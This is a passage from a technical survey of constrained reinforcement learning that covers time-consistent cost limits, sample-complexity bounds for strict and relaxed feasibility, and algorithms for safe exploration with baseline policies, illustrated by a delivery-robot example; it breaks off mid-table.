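b_y = [ b − (1 − p) × (expected cost when the agent does not reach y) ] / p

For Haviv's agent, this gives (12.5% − 0.5 × 20%)/0.5 = 5%, so only action a is allowed. For the robot, it gives 4/0.5 = 8, so the risky route is allowed. The original policy is optimal under these adjusted limits. The same Lagrange multiplier applies at every reachable state, so an agent that remembers the multiplier instead of the original limit has no reason to change its plan.

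The adjusted limit can become very lenient at states the agent rarely reaches. If the robot had a 1% chance of reaching the junction, its limit there would be 400. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that relaxing the limit this much might be unreasonable, and that many people would object to a limit that depends on events that can no longer happen.

*Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) makes the adjusted limit part of the state, so that dynamic programming works again. At the start, the robot would divide its limit of 4 between the two branches, giving 0 to the street and 8 to the junction, for an average of 4. The plan is then consistent, but the risky route is as risky as before. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) takes a related approach that tracks a "risk-to-go", and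 applies it to Haviv's example.

### Limits at every state

Haviv favours sample-path constraints, which apply to each run separately. These avoid the conflict with Bellman's principle but can leave no safe policy. In his example, half of all runs spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does, so no policy could keep every run within a 12.5% limit. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should apply only to what the agent can control.

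Ho and colleagues propose a limit that applies after every history, where a history is everything the agent has done and observed so far:

cost so far + expected remaining cost ≤ b

They prove that if any policy meets this condition, some deterministic policy is optimal, and that Bellman's principle holds. The rover must then avoid the tunnel after the bad reading, because 8 exceeds 5. In their experiments, the resulting policies earned rewards competitive with those of ordinary constrained policies.

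Ho and colleagues describe their condition as a compromise between limiting the average and limiting the worst case. The compromise depends on the agent being uncertain about its state. The rover doesn't know whether a tunnel is rocky, so the condition counts the expected damage, and the actual damage may exceed the limit. If the agent always knows its state and each action has a fixed, non-negative cost, "cost so far" is the actual cost. The condition then limits the cost of every trajectory, so the robot must always take the careful route.

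*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) uses a threshold policy to set a separate limit for each state. From each state, the agent's expected remaining cost must not exceed the threshold policy's. If the threshold policy takes the careful route, the limit at the junction is 1, and if it takes the risky route, the limit is 8. The designer gets more control but has to find a sensible threshold policy. Chang's dynamic-programming equation searches only a subset of the policies that meet the limits, so its solution may earn less reward than the best of those policies.

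Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that any positive cost budget is inappropriate for harms that should never happen. In states where a violation-free policy exists, their method maximises reward subject to an expected remaining cost of zero. In other states of a deterministic environment, it minimises the remaining cost and returns to the violation-free region if possible. A robot already at the junction, where both routes have a cost, would take the careful one.

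They also explain why this strict division works poorly in random environments. From many states, even the safest policy has some chance of a violation, so the violation-free region may be too small to be useful. For such environments, they instead estimate the probability of a future violation and use it to balance reward against safety.

### Limits at every step

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) limits the mean cost of each action to a threshold τ, so low-cost steps can't make up for high-cost ones. The paper finds the safe actions by working backwards from the last step.

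1. At the last step, an action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ.
2. At each earlier step, an action is safe if its mean cost is at most τ and every state it can lead to has a safe action.
3. A safe policy exists if the starting state has a safe action.

The agent can then discard the unsafe actions and solve an ordinary MDP:

V_h(s) = max over safe a of [ r_h(s, a) + sum over s′ of P_h(s′ | s, a) V_{h+1}(s′) ]

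where V_h(s) is the highest reward that the agent can still collect safely from state s at step h. Zuo and colleagues prove that some deterministic safe policy achieves it from every state with a safe action, so the agent never has to randomise, as it may under an expected-cost limit.

A step-wise limit can allow a policy with a high total cost and rule out one with a low total cost. Suppose the shortcut's cost of 8 is spread over ten steps of 0.8, while the detour's cost of 1 falls on a single step. With τ = 0.8, the shortcut is safe, so the robot earns 10 with no reward shortfall. The detour is unsafe, even though it has the lowest total cost. An engineer therefore cannot tell whether a safe policy exists by comparing C(π_c) with a limit, and has to use the backward procedure instead.

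The two parts of the definition treat rare events differently. Because τ limits a mean, an action with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision with cost 1 has a mean cost of only 0.001, well below a threshold of 0.01. But the procedure rejects any action that has any chance of leading to a state with no safe action. With τ = 0.5, both routes at the robot's junction are unsafe, so setting out is unsafe too, even if the chance of reaching the junction is one in a million.

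### Combining an average with a limit on severe harm

The main argument for bounding expected cost is practical, since the problem remains a linear programme. With Cantelli's condition it is no longer linear, and limits on individual trajectories may leave no safe policy in a random environment. However, a bound on expected cost treats one severe accident as equivalent to many minor ones whenever their average costs are equal.

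A designer can address that objection and keep the linear programme by limiting minor and severe harm separately. For example, the robot could have a limit of 5 on expected cost and a second limit that allows at most 10% of deliveries to cost more than 5. The second limit is also an expected-cost limit, where the cost is 1 if a delivery exceeds 5 and 0 otherwise. The robot would take the shortcut on 10% of deliveries and the corridor on the rest, for a reward of 6.4. That is 1.2 less than it earns with the first limit alone, and 0.4 more than it would earn if no delivery could cost more than 5.

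## Learning a safe policy from data: small violations or none

An agent that learns the transition probabilities from data can only estimate a policy's cost. If it chooses a policy whose estimated cost is exactly b, the true cost may be higher. A designer can therefore give the learning algorithm one of two goals.

- Relaxed feasibility: the returned policy earns at least R(π_s) − ε and costs at most b + ε.
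- Strict feasibility: the returned policy earns at least R(π_s) − ε and costs at most b.

Here ε is the error the designer will accept. For the delivery robot with a limit of 5 and ε = 0.5, both goals require a reward of at least 7.1. The returned policy may have a cost of up to 5.5 under relaxed feasibility, but no more than 5 under strict feasibility.

Even under strict feasibility, the algorithm can fail with a small probability δ. Reducing δ takes relatively little extra data, because the amount needed grows only with log(1/δ). Lowering the chance of failure from 5% to 0.1% multiplies log(1/δ) by about 2.3.

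Both goals apply only to the policy the algorithm returns at the end. Staying safe while gathering the data is a separate problem, which the next section covers.

### Aiming below the limit

A learner can achieve strict feasibility by aiming at a lower limit, b − Δ. If its estimate of the returned policy's cost is wrong by at most Δ, the true cost is at most b. In the earlier example, the robot's planner underestimated the shortcut's cost by 1, so a plan aimed at the limit of 5 had a true cost of 5.4. With Δ = 0.4, the planner aims at 4.6, the robot takes the shortcut on 32% of deliveries, and the true cost is 4.92.

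Lowering the cost target by Δ reduces the reward, and a mixture of π_s and π_c gives an upper bound on the reduction. The argument works for any Δ up to the feasibility margin ζ.

1. Let the agent follow π_c with probability Δ/ζ and π_s otherwise.
2. π_s costs at most b and π_c costs b − ζ, so the mixture costs at most b − (Δ/ζ) × ζ = b − Δ.
3. The mixture earns R(π_s) − (Δ/ζ) [R(π_s) − R(π_c)].
4. The best policy under the lower limit earns at least as much as this mixture.

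Therefore

reward lost ≤ Δ [R(π_s) − R(π_c)] / ζ

Liu and colleagues use this argument in their 2026 paper on online learning. They then replace the difference in reward with H, the number of steps in an episode, because each step earns at most 1.

With a limit of 5 and Δ = 1, the bound for the robot is 5.6/4 = 1.4. Under the mixture in the proof, the robot takes the detour a quarter of the time and earns 6.2. The true loss is only 0.8, because the robot can take the shortcut less often instead of taking the detour. The bound equals the true loss only at Δ = 4, when the detour is the only safe route left.

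### A model-based primal-dual algorithm

Vaswani and colleagues present an algorithm that achieves either goal, depending on its settings. It uses the same kind of simulator as their procedure for estimating the margin. The learner already knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 at each step. The description below converts their constraint rewards to costs.

1. Draw N next states for each pair of state and action, and use the observed frequencies as transition probabilities.
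2. Add a small random bonus to every reward.
3. Choose a working limit b′, slightly above b for relaxed feasibility and slightly below b for strict feasibility.
4. Starting from λ = 0, solve an ordinary MDP in the learned model with reward r − λc. Then change λ in proportion to the policy's estimated cost minus b′, keep it between 0 and a cap U, and round it to the nearest point on a fine grid.
5. Repeat step 4 T times and return a mixture that gives each of the T policies equal weight.

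Returning a mixture avoids the oscillation problem described earlier.

The random bonus and the grid are there for the proof. The algorithm chooses and evaluates its policies with the same samples, so error bounds for a policy fixed in advance do not apply. Rounding λ to the grid leaves a finite number of ordinary MDPs that the algorithm might have to solve. With high probability, the random bonus gives every state in each of these MDPs a best action with a clear lead over the second best, so small changes in reward leave the policy unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues can then bound the error for all the resulting policies at once, without an accurate estimate of every transition probability. They note that any other CMDP solver would work for relaxed feasibility, but the sample bound available for an arbitrary solver grows with the square of the number of states.

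For relaxed feasibility, the working limit is b + 3ε/8. The added 3ε/8 keeps π_s feasible in the learned model even if the model slightly overestimates the cost of π_s. It also gives π_c some slack when the true margin ζ is zero. Since slack bounds the Lagrange multiplier, the cap U can depend on ε instead of ζ, and the sample bound no longer depends on ζ.

For strict feasibility, the working limit is b − Δ, with Δ = ε(1 − γ)ζ/40 in the proof (the theorem statement has 20 instead of 40). Under the learned model, the cost of π_s may be as high as b + Δ, 2Δ above the working limit. The loss from tightening is therefore at most 2Δ times the multiplier.

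The repetitions in step 4 take computing time but no new samples. T grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε⁴) for relaxed feasibility and as 1/((1 − γ)⁶ζ⁴ε²) for strict feasibility. With γ = 0.9 and ε = ζ = 1, and ignoring constants, that means solving 10,000 ordinary MDPs for relaxed feasibility and a million for strict feasibility.

### How much more data strict feasibility needs

With S states and A actions, the total number of samples the algorithm needs is, up to logarithmic factors,

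relaxed: SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

strict: SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The relaxed bound matches the best possible bound for an ordinary MDP, so if a small violation is acceptable, a cost limit adds almost nothing to the data needed to learn a policy in the worst case.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible total cost. The strict bound is H²/ζ² times the relaxed bound, so it is 100 times larger when the margin ζ is one tenth of H and 10,000 times larger when ζ is one hundredth of H. Costs are never negative, so ζ cannot exceed the limit b. If b = 1 and H = 100, the strict bound is at least 10,000 times the relaxed bound, even if some policy has zero total cost.

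The mixing argument explains this ratio. Suppose an algorithm for relaxed feasibility runs with accuracy ε′ and a limit of b − ε′. The policy it returns costs at most b. The lower limit reduces the reward by at most ε′H/ζ, and the algorithm's own error reduces it by at most another ε′. Setting ε′ = εζ/(2H) keeps the total loss within ε, because ζ is at most H. Putting ε′ in place of ε in the relaxed bound gives

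SAH³ / ε′² = 4SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²)

which is the strict bound apart from the factor of 4.

The sample sizes in Vaswani and colleagues' proofs contain a factor of 64 for relaxed feasibility and 160,000 for strict feasibility, so the ratio of the strict sample size to the relaxed one is 2,500 times H²/ζ². The shorter argument gives a factor of only 4, so most of the factor of 2,500 comes from the method of proof.

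### Why costs need such precise estimates

Vaswani and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm for strict feasibility needs about as many samples as theirs. They explain the idea with a choice between two actions. Action 1 has reward H and cost b + ζ, and action 2 has reward 0 and cost b − ζ. The safe optimum chooses each action half the time and earns H/2.

Suppose the learner overestimates the cost of action 2 by ε′ and knows everything else exactly. To keep the estimated cost within the limit, it must choose action 2 with probability ζ/(2ζ − ε′), which is about 1/2 + ε′/(4ζ). This reduces its reward by about Hε′/(4ζ). With H = 100 and ζ = 1, an error of 0.1 in the cost reduces the reward by about 2.6. To keep the loss near ε, the learner has to estimate costs to within about εζ/H, or ε(1 − γ)ζ.

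The full proof uses SA + 1 almost identical CMDPs. The agent starts at the root of a binary tree and can walk to any of S + 1 gates. At each gate it chooses between two branches. One gives no reward and has a cost ζ below the limit. The other gives a reward of 1 per step for as long as the agent stays there, but its total cost exceeds the limit by an amount proportional to ζ. The agent's action on this branch determines its chance of staying for another step.

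In the first CMDP, the best place to stay is behind one particular gate. In each of the others, a different action behind another gate gives a slightly better chance of staying, which raises the reward and lowers the cost, both by order ε′ = ε(1 − γ)ζ. The learner could ignore such a small difference in reward if there were no cost limit, but under the limit, the lower cost lets the agent choose the rewarding branch more often, which raises the optimal reward by about ε. The learner therefore has to find this action among SA candidates.

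To test one candidate, the learner must distinguish two probabilities of staying that differ by about (1 − γ)²ε′. The probability of leaving is itself only about 1 − γ, so the test takes roughly

(1 − γ) / ((1 − γ)²ε′)² = 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε′²)

samples. Substituting ε′ = ε(1 − γ)ζ and multiplying by SA gives the strict bound. The theorem covers discount factors close to 1 and sufficiently small values of ε and δ.

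### Learning without a simulator

A simulator lets the learner sample any state directly. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the results to online learning, where the agent has to reach a state before it can collect data there. For episodes of H steps, their bounds are SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility, up to logarithmic factors.

Before each episode, their algorithm runs the primal-dual updates in a learned model. For actions the agent has rarely tried, the model overestimates reward and underestimates cost to encourage exploration. The agent then follows the resulting mixture of policies for one episode. The algorithm updates its transition probabilities only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and at the end it returns a mixture of the policies from all the episodes.

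A short calculation gives the strict bound. Over K episodes, errors in the learned model can add a total violation of about √(SAH³K). Aiming Δ below the limit reduces that total by KΔ, which outweighs the errors once K exceeds about SAH³/Δ². With Liu and colleagues' choice of Δ = ζε/(2H), this threshold is about 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

In this calculation, low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, so individual episodes can exceed the limit. The returned mixture can likewise include unsafe policies, provided its expected cost is at most b.

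The bound for relaxed feasibility matches a known lower bound for ordinary MDPs. For strict feasibility, Liu and colleagues rely on Vaswani and colleagues' lower bound for discounted problems with a simulator. A lower bound that holds with a simulator also holds for online algorithms, since a simulator can generate whole episodes. But Liu and colleagues state the conversion from discounted problems to episodes in one sentence, without a separate proof.

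### Several limits and long-run averages

With d constraints, Buckley and colleagues multiply the relaxed bound by d and the strict bound by d³. The extra d² comes from the grid, because the number of possible combinations of multipliers grows exponentially with d. They suspect that d³ can be improved, since a 2021 bound from *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* grows only in proportion to d. But that bound has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, Buckley and colleagues' strict bound is smaller when there are fewer than 10 constraints.

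The mixing argument supports their suspicion. It still works with several limits if the policy with the largest joint margin replaces π_c. A learner can therefore lower every limit by ε′ and run the relaxed algorithm, which makes the strict bound grow as d instead of d³.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies long-run average reward and cost, where no discount factor or episode length limits how far ahead the agent must look. Two other quantities are used instead. B bounds the expected time before the agent settles into the states it will keep visiting. W bounds the bias span, which measures how much the starting state affects total reward or cost beyond the long-run average. The algorithm solves a discounted problem with a discount factor γ very close to 1, and the strict goal requires γ to be even closer to 1.

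| Setting | Relaxed | Strict | Counted in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one limit (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | samples |
| Discounted, d limits (Buckley and colleagues) | dSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | d³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | samples |
| Online episodes of H steps (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | episodes |
| Long-run average (Wei and colleagues) | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ζ²) | samples |

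In the long-run average setting, ζ is a margin per step and lies between 0 and 1, so the strict bound is 1/ζ² times the relaxed one. For episodes, the ratio is H²/ζ², which takes the same form when the margin is divided by H to give a margin per step. With one limit, the extra data therefore depends on the margin as a fraction of the largest possible cost.

Wei and colleagues prove lower bounds showing that the factor of 1/ζ² is unavoidable. The part of these bounds that involves B applies only to algorithms that sample every state and action equally often. Their upper bounds also assume a condition on how much discounted totals vary.

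### When the learner does not know the margin

All these algorithms for strict feasibility use ζ, or a positive lower bound on it, to choose their settings. With one constraint and a simulator, the learner can estimate ζ first, and the bound for estimating it never exceeds the bound for learning a strictly feasible policy. Liu and colleagues treat ζ as an input, and Wei and colleagues assume a known lower bound on it.

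If the learner underestimates the margin, it stays safe but collects more data than it needs. Using half the true value quadruples the bound. Overestimating the margin is more dangerous, because ζ also determines the cap on the multiplier. If the cap is 0.5 for the robot, the algorithm returns a policy that always takes the shortcut, at a cost of 8, because the shortcut is the best route for every λ below 0.8.

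A designer can avoid this risk by lowering the limit by a chosen ε′ and running the relaxed algorithm, whose cap does not depend on ζ. If some policy can meet the lower limit, the returned policy's cost is at most b. Without knowing ζ, the designer cannot predict how much reward this will lose.

#### A margin near zero

As ζ approaches zero, the strict bound grows without limit, while the relaxed bound does not change. Two small problems show why strict feasibility is hard when the margin is zero. In the first, action A has cost b and action B has cost b + η. In the second, the costs are swapped. The margin is zero in both, and the only safe policy is to always choose the lower-cost action.

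If the learner sees only noisy costs, it needs about 1/η² observations to tell the two problems apart. Since η can be arbitrarily small, no fixed amount of data is enough for every such pair. Relaxed feasibility avoids this difficulty because both actions are acceptable once η is below ε. A third action with cost b − ζ also avoids it, because the learner can mix in enough of that action to stay safe without finding out whether A or B has the lower cost.

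In offline learning, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded data. By the same argument, Slater's condition is necessary to guarantee zero violation in every problem, because a fixed data set cannot separate A from B for every η. The condition is not necessary in a problem where the designer already knows that the policy that produced the data is safe. The learner can then return that policy whatever the margin, although its reward may be much lower than that of π_s. A positive margin is also not sufficient, because the robot cannot learn the costs of the detour and the corridor if the data contain no trips by either route.

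### Worst-case bounds and ordinary problems

The strict bound is based on the worst case, in which lowering the limit by one unit loses H/ζ units of reward. The actual loss per unit is the slope of the trade-off curve just below b, which can be much smaller. For the robot, whose largest possible reward is 10, the worst-case figure is 10/4 = 2.5 and the actual slope is 0.8. Lowering the limit by a small ε′ loses at most 1.8ε′ in reward, including the algorithm's own error, compared with 3.5ε′ in the worst case. The robot can therefore use a larger ε′ for the same total loss, which reduces the data it needs to about a quarter.

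If π_r stays below the safety limit by a margin, strict feasibility may need no extra data. With a limit of 9, the robot can aim for 8 and still take the shortcut every time. For any ε up to 1, it can run the relaxed algorithm with a limit of 9 − ε and achieve strict feasibility with the same accuracy and number of samples. The H²/ζ² penalty therefore matters mainly when the limit reduces the achievable reward.

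The bounds are also too large for planning data collection. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and ζ = 10, the leading terms are 10 billion samples for relaxed feasibility and a trillion for strict feasibility, before constants and logarithms. The lower bound comes from problems designed so that one action among SA candidates is only slightly better than the others. Ordinary problems may have much clearer differences between actions.

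Bounds that account for such differences can grow more slowly as ε shrinks. Jiang and Ye (2024) claim a rate of 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*. The worst-case lower bounds grow as 1/ε², so a 1/ε bound can hold only if it also depends on features of the particular problem. At that rate, halving ε doubles the amount of data needed instead of quadrupling it.

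## Exploring without breaking the cost limit

When an agent learns by acting in the world, its mistakes have real consequences. The delivery robot passes real people from its first delivery, when it knows least. A designer may therefore want every policy the agent follows while learning to be safe, not only the final one.

Regret measures the price of learning in lost reward. If the agent follows policy π_k in episode k, its regret over T episodes is

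regret = sum over k from 1 to T of [ R(π_s) − R(π_k) ]

The usual aim is for regret to grow roughly in proportion to √T, where T is the number of episodes. Regret of 100 after 10,000 episodes is an average loss of 0.01 per episode, and this average keeps falling as T grows.

The benchmark is π_s because no safe learner could match π_r's reward. Even a robot that knew every cost and reward from the start and followed π_s would earn 2.4 less reward than π_r on each delivery, so its regret against π_r would keep growing at that rate.

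However, an agent that breaks the cost limit can have negative regret when π_s is the benchmark. If the robot always takes the shortcut, its regret is −2.4 per delivery, but every delivery exceeds the limit by 3. Regret is therefore of little use without a count of violations.

### Three ways to count violations

- Net violation adds up C(π_k) − b over all episodes, so episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. A negative total counts as zero.
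- Summed positive violation adds up only the excesses.
- A limit in every episode requires C(π_k) ≤ b for every k. The guarantee usually takes the form that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no episode breaks the limit.

Suppose the robot alternates between the detour and the shortcut, starting with the detour. Its cost averages 4.5, and its net violation is zero throughout. But every second episode exceeds the limit by 3, so the summed positive violation after 1,000 deliveries is 1,500.

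Net violation also lets an agent break the limit first and make up for it later. A robot that takes the shortcut 100 times exceeds the limit by 300 in total, but 150 trips along the corridor, each 2 below the limit, bring its net violation back to zero. Stradi and colleagues call such cancellations unreasonable in practice, since avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash.

Now suppose the robot tosses a fair coin before each delivery to choose between the same two routes. Its policy in every episode is a mixture with an expected cost of 4.5, which satisfies all three measures. Over 1,000 deliveries it takes the shortcut about 500 times, about as often as the alternating robot. The only difference is that we can predict which half of the alternating robot's deliveries will have a cost of 8.

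The objection about crashes therefore also applies to the coin, and a designer who accepts it needs one of the limits on individual runs or steps described earlier.

### Why the first episode needs a baseline

Before its first episode, an agent without prior knowledge cannot choose a policy that is sure to be safe. Suppose the limit is 4 and there are two routes, one with cost 1 and the other with cost 8, but the agent doesn't know which is which. If it takes the first route with probability x, its expected cost is 8 − 7x if that route has cost 1, and 1 + 7x if it has cost 8. These add up to 9, so for every x at least one of them is 4.5 or more, which is over the limit.

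Stradi and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Bernasconi and co-authors that, without some further knowledge, no algorithm can be safe in every episode and also have regret that grows more slowly than T, even in problems with a single state. The usual remedy is to give the agent a baseline policy, known to be safe, before it starts learning. The baseline margin, m, is b minus the baseline's expected cost.

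The margin between the baseline policy's cost and the limit has to be positive. If the baseline used the whole limit, even a small chance of following an untested policy could push the cost over it, so the agent could never try anything new.

#### When a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows it

An agent without a baseline must accept some violations, but it can keep their total bounded. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. Its algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, uses optimistic cost estimates, which are deliberately low. These encourage exploration but lead to violations, so the algorithm compensates by lowering the cost limit in episode k by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k.

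These reductions add up to about √T, the same rate at which violations from estimation errors accumulate. Later episodes that stay under the limit can then offset earlier ones that exceeded it, so the net violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. The guarantee does not bound how far any single episode exceeds the limit.

Stradi and colleagues instead bound the sum of positive violations, which rules out such cancelling. Their algorithm CV-OPS uses a limited number of episodes to find a strictly safe policy, which then serves as a baseline. Another of their algorithms, SV-OPS, only requires that a safe policy exists, even one with no margin, but its summed violation keeps growing.

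The table leaves out logarithms and problem parameters other than the margins. For OptPess-PrimalDual, m is b minus the known cost.

| What the agent knows | Algorithm | Violation while learning | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safe policy exists | SV-OPS | summed positive violation of order √T | √T |
| The cost of some strictly safe policy | OptPess-PrimalDual | bounded net violation | √T/m |
| A strictly safe policy exists | CV-OPS | summed positive violation of order 1/ζ⁴ | √T/min{ζ, ζ²} + 1/ζ⁴ |
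| A strictly safe policy and its cost | OptPess-LP | none in any episode | √T/m + 1/min{m, m²} |

"Bounded" can still be large. With ζ = 0.1, the factor 1/ζ⁴ is 10,000 before any other parameters enter.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A safe learner must try unfamiliar actions, or it will never find π_s, but it must also avoid policies whose cost it doesn't know well enough. Liu and colleagues handle these conflicting needs with opposite biases in OptPess-LP, their algorithm for agents with a baseline. Before each episode, the agent takes these steps:

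1. It estimates transition probabilities, rewards and costs from its experience so far.
2. It adds a bonus to each reward estimate and a penalty to each cost estimate. Both shrink as one over the square root of the number of visits.
3. It computes the baseline's cost with the penalties included. If they use up half of the baseline margin or more, it follows the baseline for this episode.
4. Otherwise it considers every policy whose penalised cost is at most b, and follows the one with the highest reward, bonuses included. A linear programme finds it.

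With high probability, a policy's penalised cost is at least its true cost, so every policy that passes the test in step 4 is safe.

The penalties can also exclude π_s. Suppose they raise its estimated cost from 5 to 6 and leave the detour's at 1. A mixture that takes the detour 20% of the time has an estimated cost of 5 and is allowed, but it earns 1.12 less than π_s. If the baseline had a cost of 4 instead of 1, the mixture would have to use it half the time. Liu and colleagues therefore add a term proportional to 1/m to the reward bonus, so that the inflated reward of the chosen policy is at least the true reward of π_s. The regret is then at most about the sum of the bonuses, which is why m appears in the denominator of the bound.

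Bura and colleagues argue that OptPess-LP is too conservative. When they implemented it, it kept choosing the baseline for long sequences of episodes, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second source of optimism by also planning with the most favourable plausible transition model. That model might understate a policy's cost, so the cost penalty includes the largest error that could result from using it instead of the true model. The added optimism reduces the regret bound by a factor of √S, where S is the number of states.

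DOPE starts by following the baseline for a fixed number of episodes on the order of S²AH⁴/m², where A is the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is 125,000 episodes for 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a margin of 4, or 2 million if the margin is 1.

During this phase the agent learns only about the states that the baseline visits. That is enough to begin with, because once the agent knows the baseline's cost accurately, it can use the remaining margin below the cost limit to make small departures from the baseline. The agent then learns about neighbouring states, which lets it make larger departures safely.

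Both algorithms' guarantees cover finite problems with a fixed transition model, and the main analyses assume that the agent knows its baseline's expected cost exactly. Liu and colleagues show in an appendix that OptPess-LP can work without knowing this cost exactly.

### The mixing rule

An agent can also start exploring in its first episode. S-OPS, the algorithm that Stradi and colleagues designed for agents with a baseline, picks a candidate policy and tosses a weighted coin between it and the baseline. If w is a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's cost and exceeds b, the agent follows the baseline with probability

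p = (w − b) / (w − C(baseline))

and the candidate otherwise. If w is at most b, the agent simply follows the candidate. With several limits, it computes p for each limit that the candidate might break and uses the largest.

The formula comes from setting the mixture's estimated cost, p × C(baseline) + (1 − p) × w, equal to b. With high probability, w is at least the candidate's true cost, so the mixture is safe even when the candidate alone would exceed the cost limit.

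Suppose the candidate is the shortcut and the robot's estimate is w = 9, with a limit of 5.

| Baseline cost | Margin m | Chance of following the baseline | Chance of trying the candidate | True cost of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

The baseline with the smaller margin gives the robot only 40% as many chances to learn about the shortcut. In the first episode the robot has no data, so w is the highest cost an episode can have. If w is 10 and the baseline is the detour, the robot can still follow an untested policy with probability 4/9.

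S-OPS chooses the candidate optimistically from all policies that would be safe if costs were as low as the data allow. With high probability, this set always includes π_s. The algorithm also works when rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as long as the cost distribution stays the same. In that case, π_s is the single safe policy that earns the most over all T episodes, which the agent could identify only in hindsight.

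#### Why the regret grows as 1/m

Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √T/min{m, m²}, which is √T/m² when the margin is below 1. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, improved this to √T/m without changing how S-OPS works. Their argument starts by rearranging the mixing rule for one limit:

p = (1 − p) × (w − b) / m

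The term (1 − p) × (w − b) is the candidate's estimated excess cost, weighted by the chance that the agent follows the candidate. When the agent rarely follows the candidate, this weight is small. Each time the agent does follow it, the agent collects data that reduce the estimation error that causes the excess. The total of this term over T episodes therefore grows only as √T, regardless of the margin, so the expected number of baseline episodes is of order √T/m.

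The earlier analysis left out the weight and used only the fact that the agent follows the candidate with probability at least m/H. This crude estimate worsened its result by a further factor of H/m.

### Searching for a better baseline

Even √T/m can be much larger than necessary, because m depends on the baseline the designer had available. Stradi and colleagues proved a lower bound of √T/ζ for this setting, where ζ is the feasibility margin, the largest margin of any policy. An agent that started with a baseline of margin ζ could match this bound. Zuo and Stradi's new algorithm, MA-OPS, finds a policy with a margin of at least ζ/2 and never breaks the limit during the search.

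1. The agent computes the largest margin that any policy could have if costs were as low, and transitions as favourable, as the data allow. With high probability this optimistic figure is at least ζ. The policy that attains it becomes the candidate.
2. If the original baseline's margin is at least half the optimistic figure, the search ends and the agent keeps its baseline.
3. Otherwise the agent computes a pessimistic margin for the candidate, using high cost estimates and unfavourable transitions. If this is at least half the optimistic figure, the candidate becomes the new baseline and the search ends.
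4. If neither test succeeds, the agent mixes the candidate with the original baseline by the rule above, until it has followed the candidate once. It then updates its estimates and returns to step 1.

After the search, the agent runs S-OPS with the baseline it has selected.

With one constraint, π_c has the largest margin, so the search amounts to cautious cost minimisation and ignores reward. It doesn't need to find π_c exactly. Suppose that, according to the robot's data, the detour costs between 0.5 and 2.5 and no other policy could cost less than 0.5. The optimistic margin is then 4.5 and the pessimistic margin is 2.5. The search ends because 2.5 is more than half of 4.5.

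#### How long the search takes

The number of search episodes is of order 1/(mζ). After n runs of candidate policies, the error in the margin estimates shrinks as 1/√n. This error must fall to about ζ/2, which takes on the order of 1/ζ² runs.

The agent must also follow the original baseline between those runs. By the mixing rule, the expected number of baseline episodes before each run is at most the candidate's estimated excess divided by m. For a candidate with w = 9, this limit is one episode with a margin of 4 and four episodes with a margin of 1. Over the whole search, the estimated excesses add up to at most about √n, or 1/ζ, so the expected total number of baseline episodes is at most about 1/(mζ).

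The search length does not depend on T, so for the full run Zuo and Stradi obtain regret of order

√T/ζ + 1/(mζ)

leaving out logarithms and other problem parameters. A poor initial baseline now adds a one-off cost, where previously it made every later stage of learning slower.

#### The lower bound

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that stays safe in every episode can improve on either term in the worst case. The proof covers margins with m ≤ ζ ≤ 1/8 and at least 1/(mζ) episodes, and it uses only one-step episodes with three actions.

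The first term arises because the agent cannot reliably tell whether an action is slightly too costly. Suppose the most rewarding action costs exactly b in one problem and about 1/√T more in another. T observations are not enough to distinguish the two problems reliably. To be safe in the second, the agent must choose other actions with probability about 1/(ζ√T) in every episode, so it must also do so in the first, where this only loses reward. With ζ = 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, the possible excess cost is about 0.01, and the agent must choose a less rewarding action about 10% of the time. If each such choice loses 1 unit of reward, the total loss is about 1,000, which equals √T/ζ.

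For the second term, two rewarding actions have their costs swapped between two problems, so a different action has the large margin ζ in each. A policy that is safe in both can give these actions a combined probability of only about m/ζ. Observing either action once gives information proportional to ζ², so the agent gains about mζ of information per episode. It therefore needs about 1/(mζ) episodes to tell the problems apart, and until then it mostly follows a baseline that earns less.

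#### Comparing the bounds

The next table lists methods that satisfy the cost limit in every episode. Yu and co-authors refined DOPE into DOPE+ in 2025, and Zuo and Stradi report the bound for DOPE+. The last column assumes a million episodes, m = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1.

| Method | Rewards between episodes | Order of regret | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
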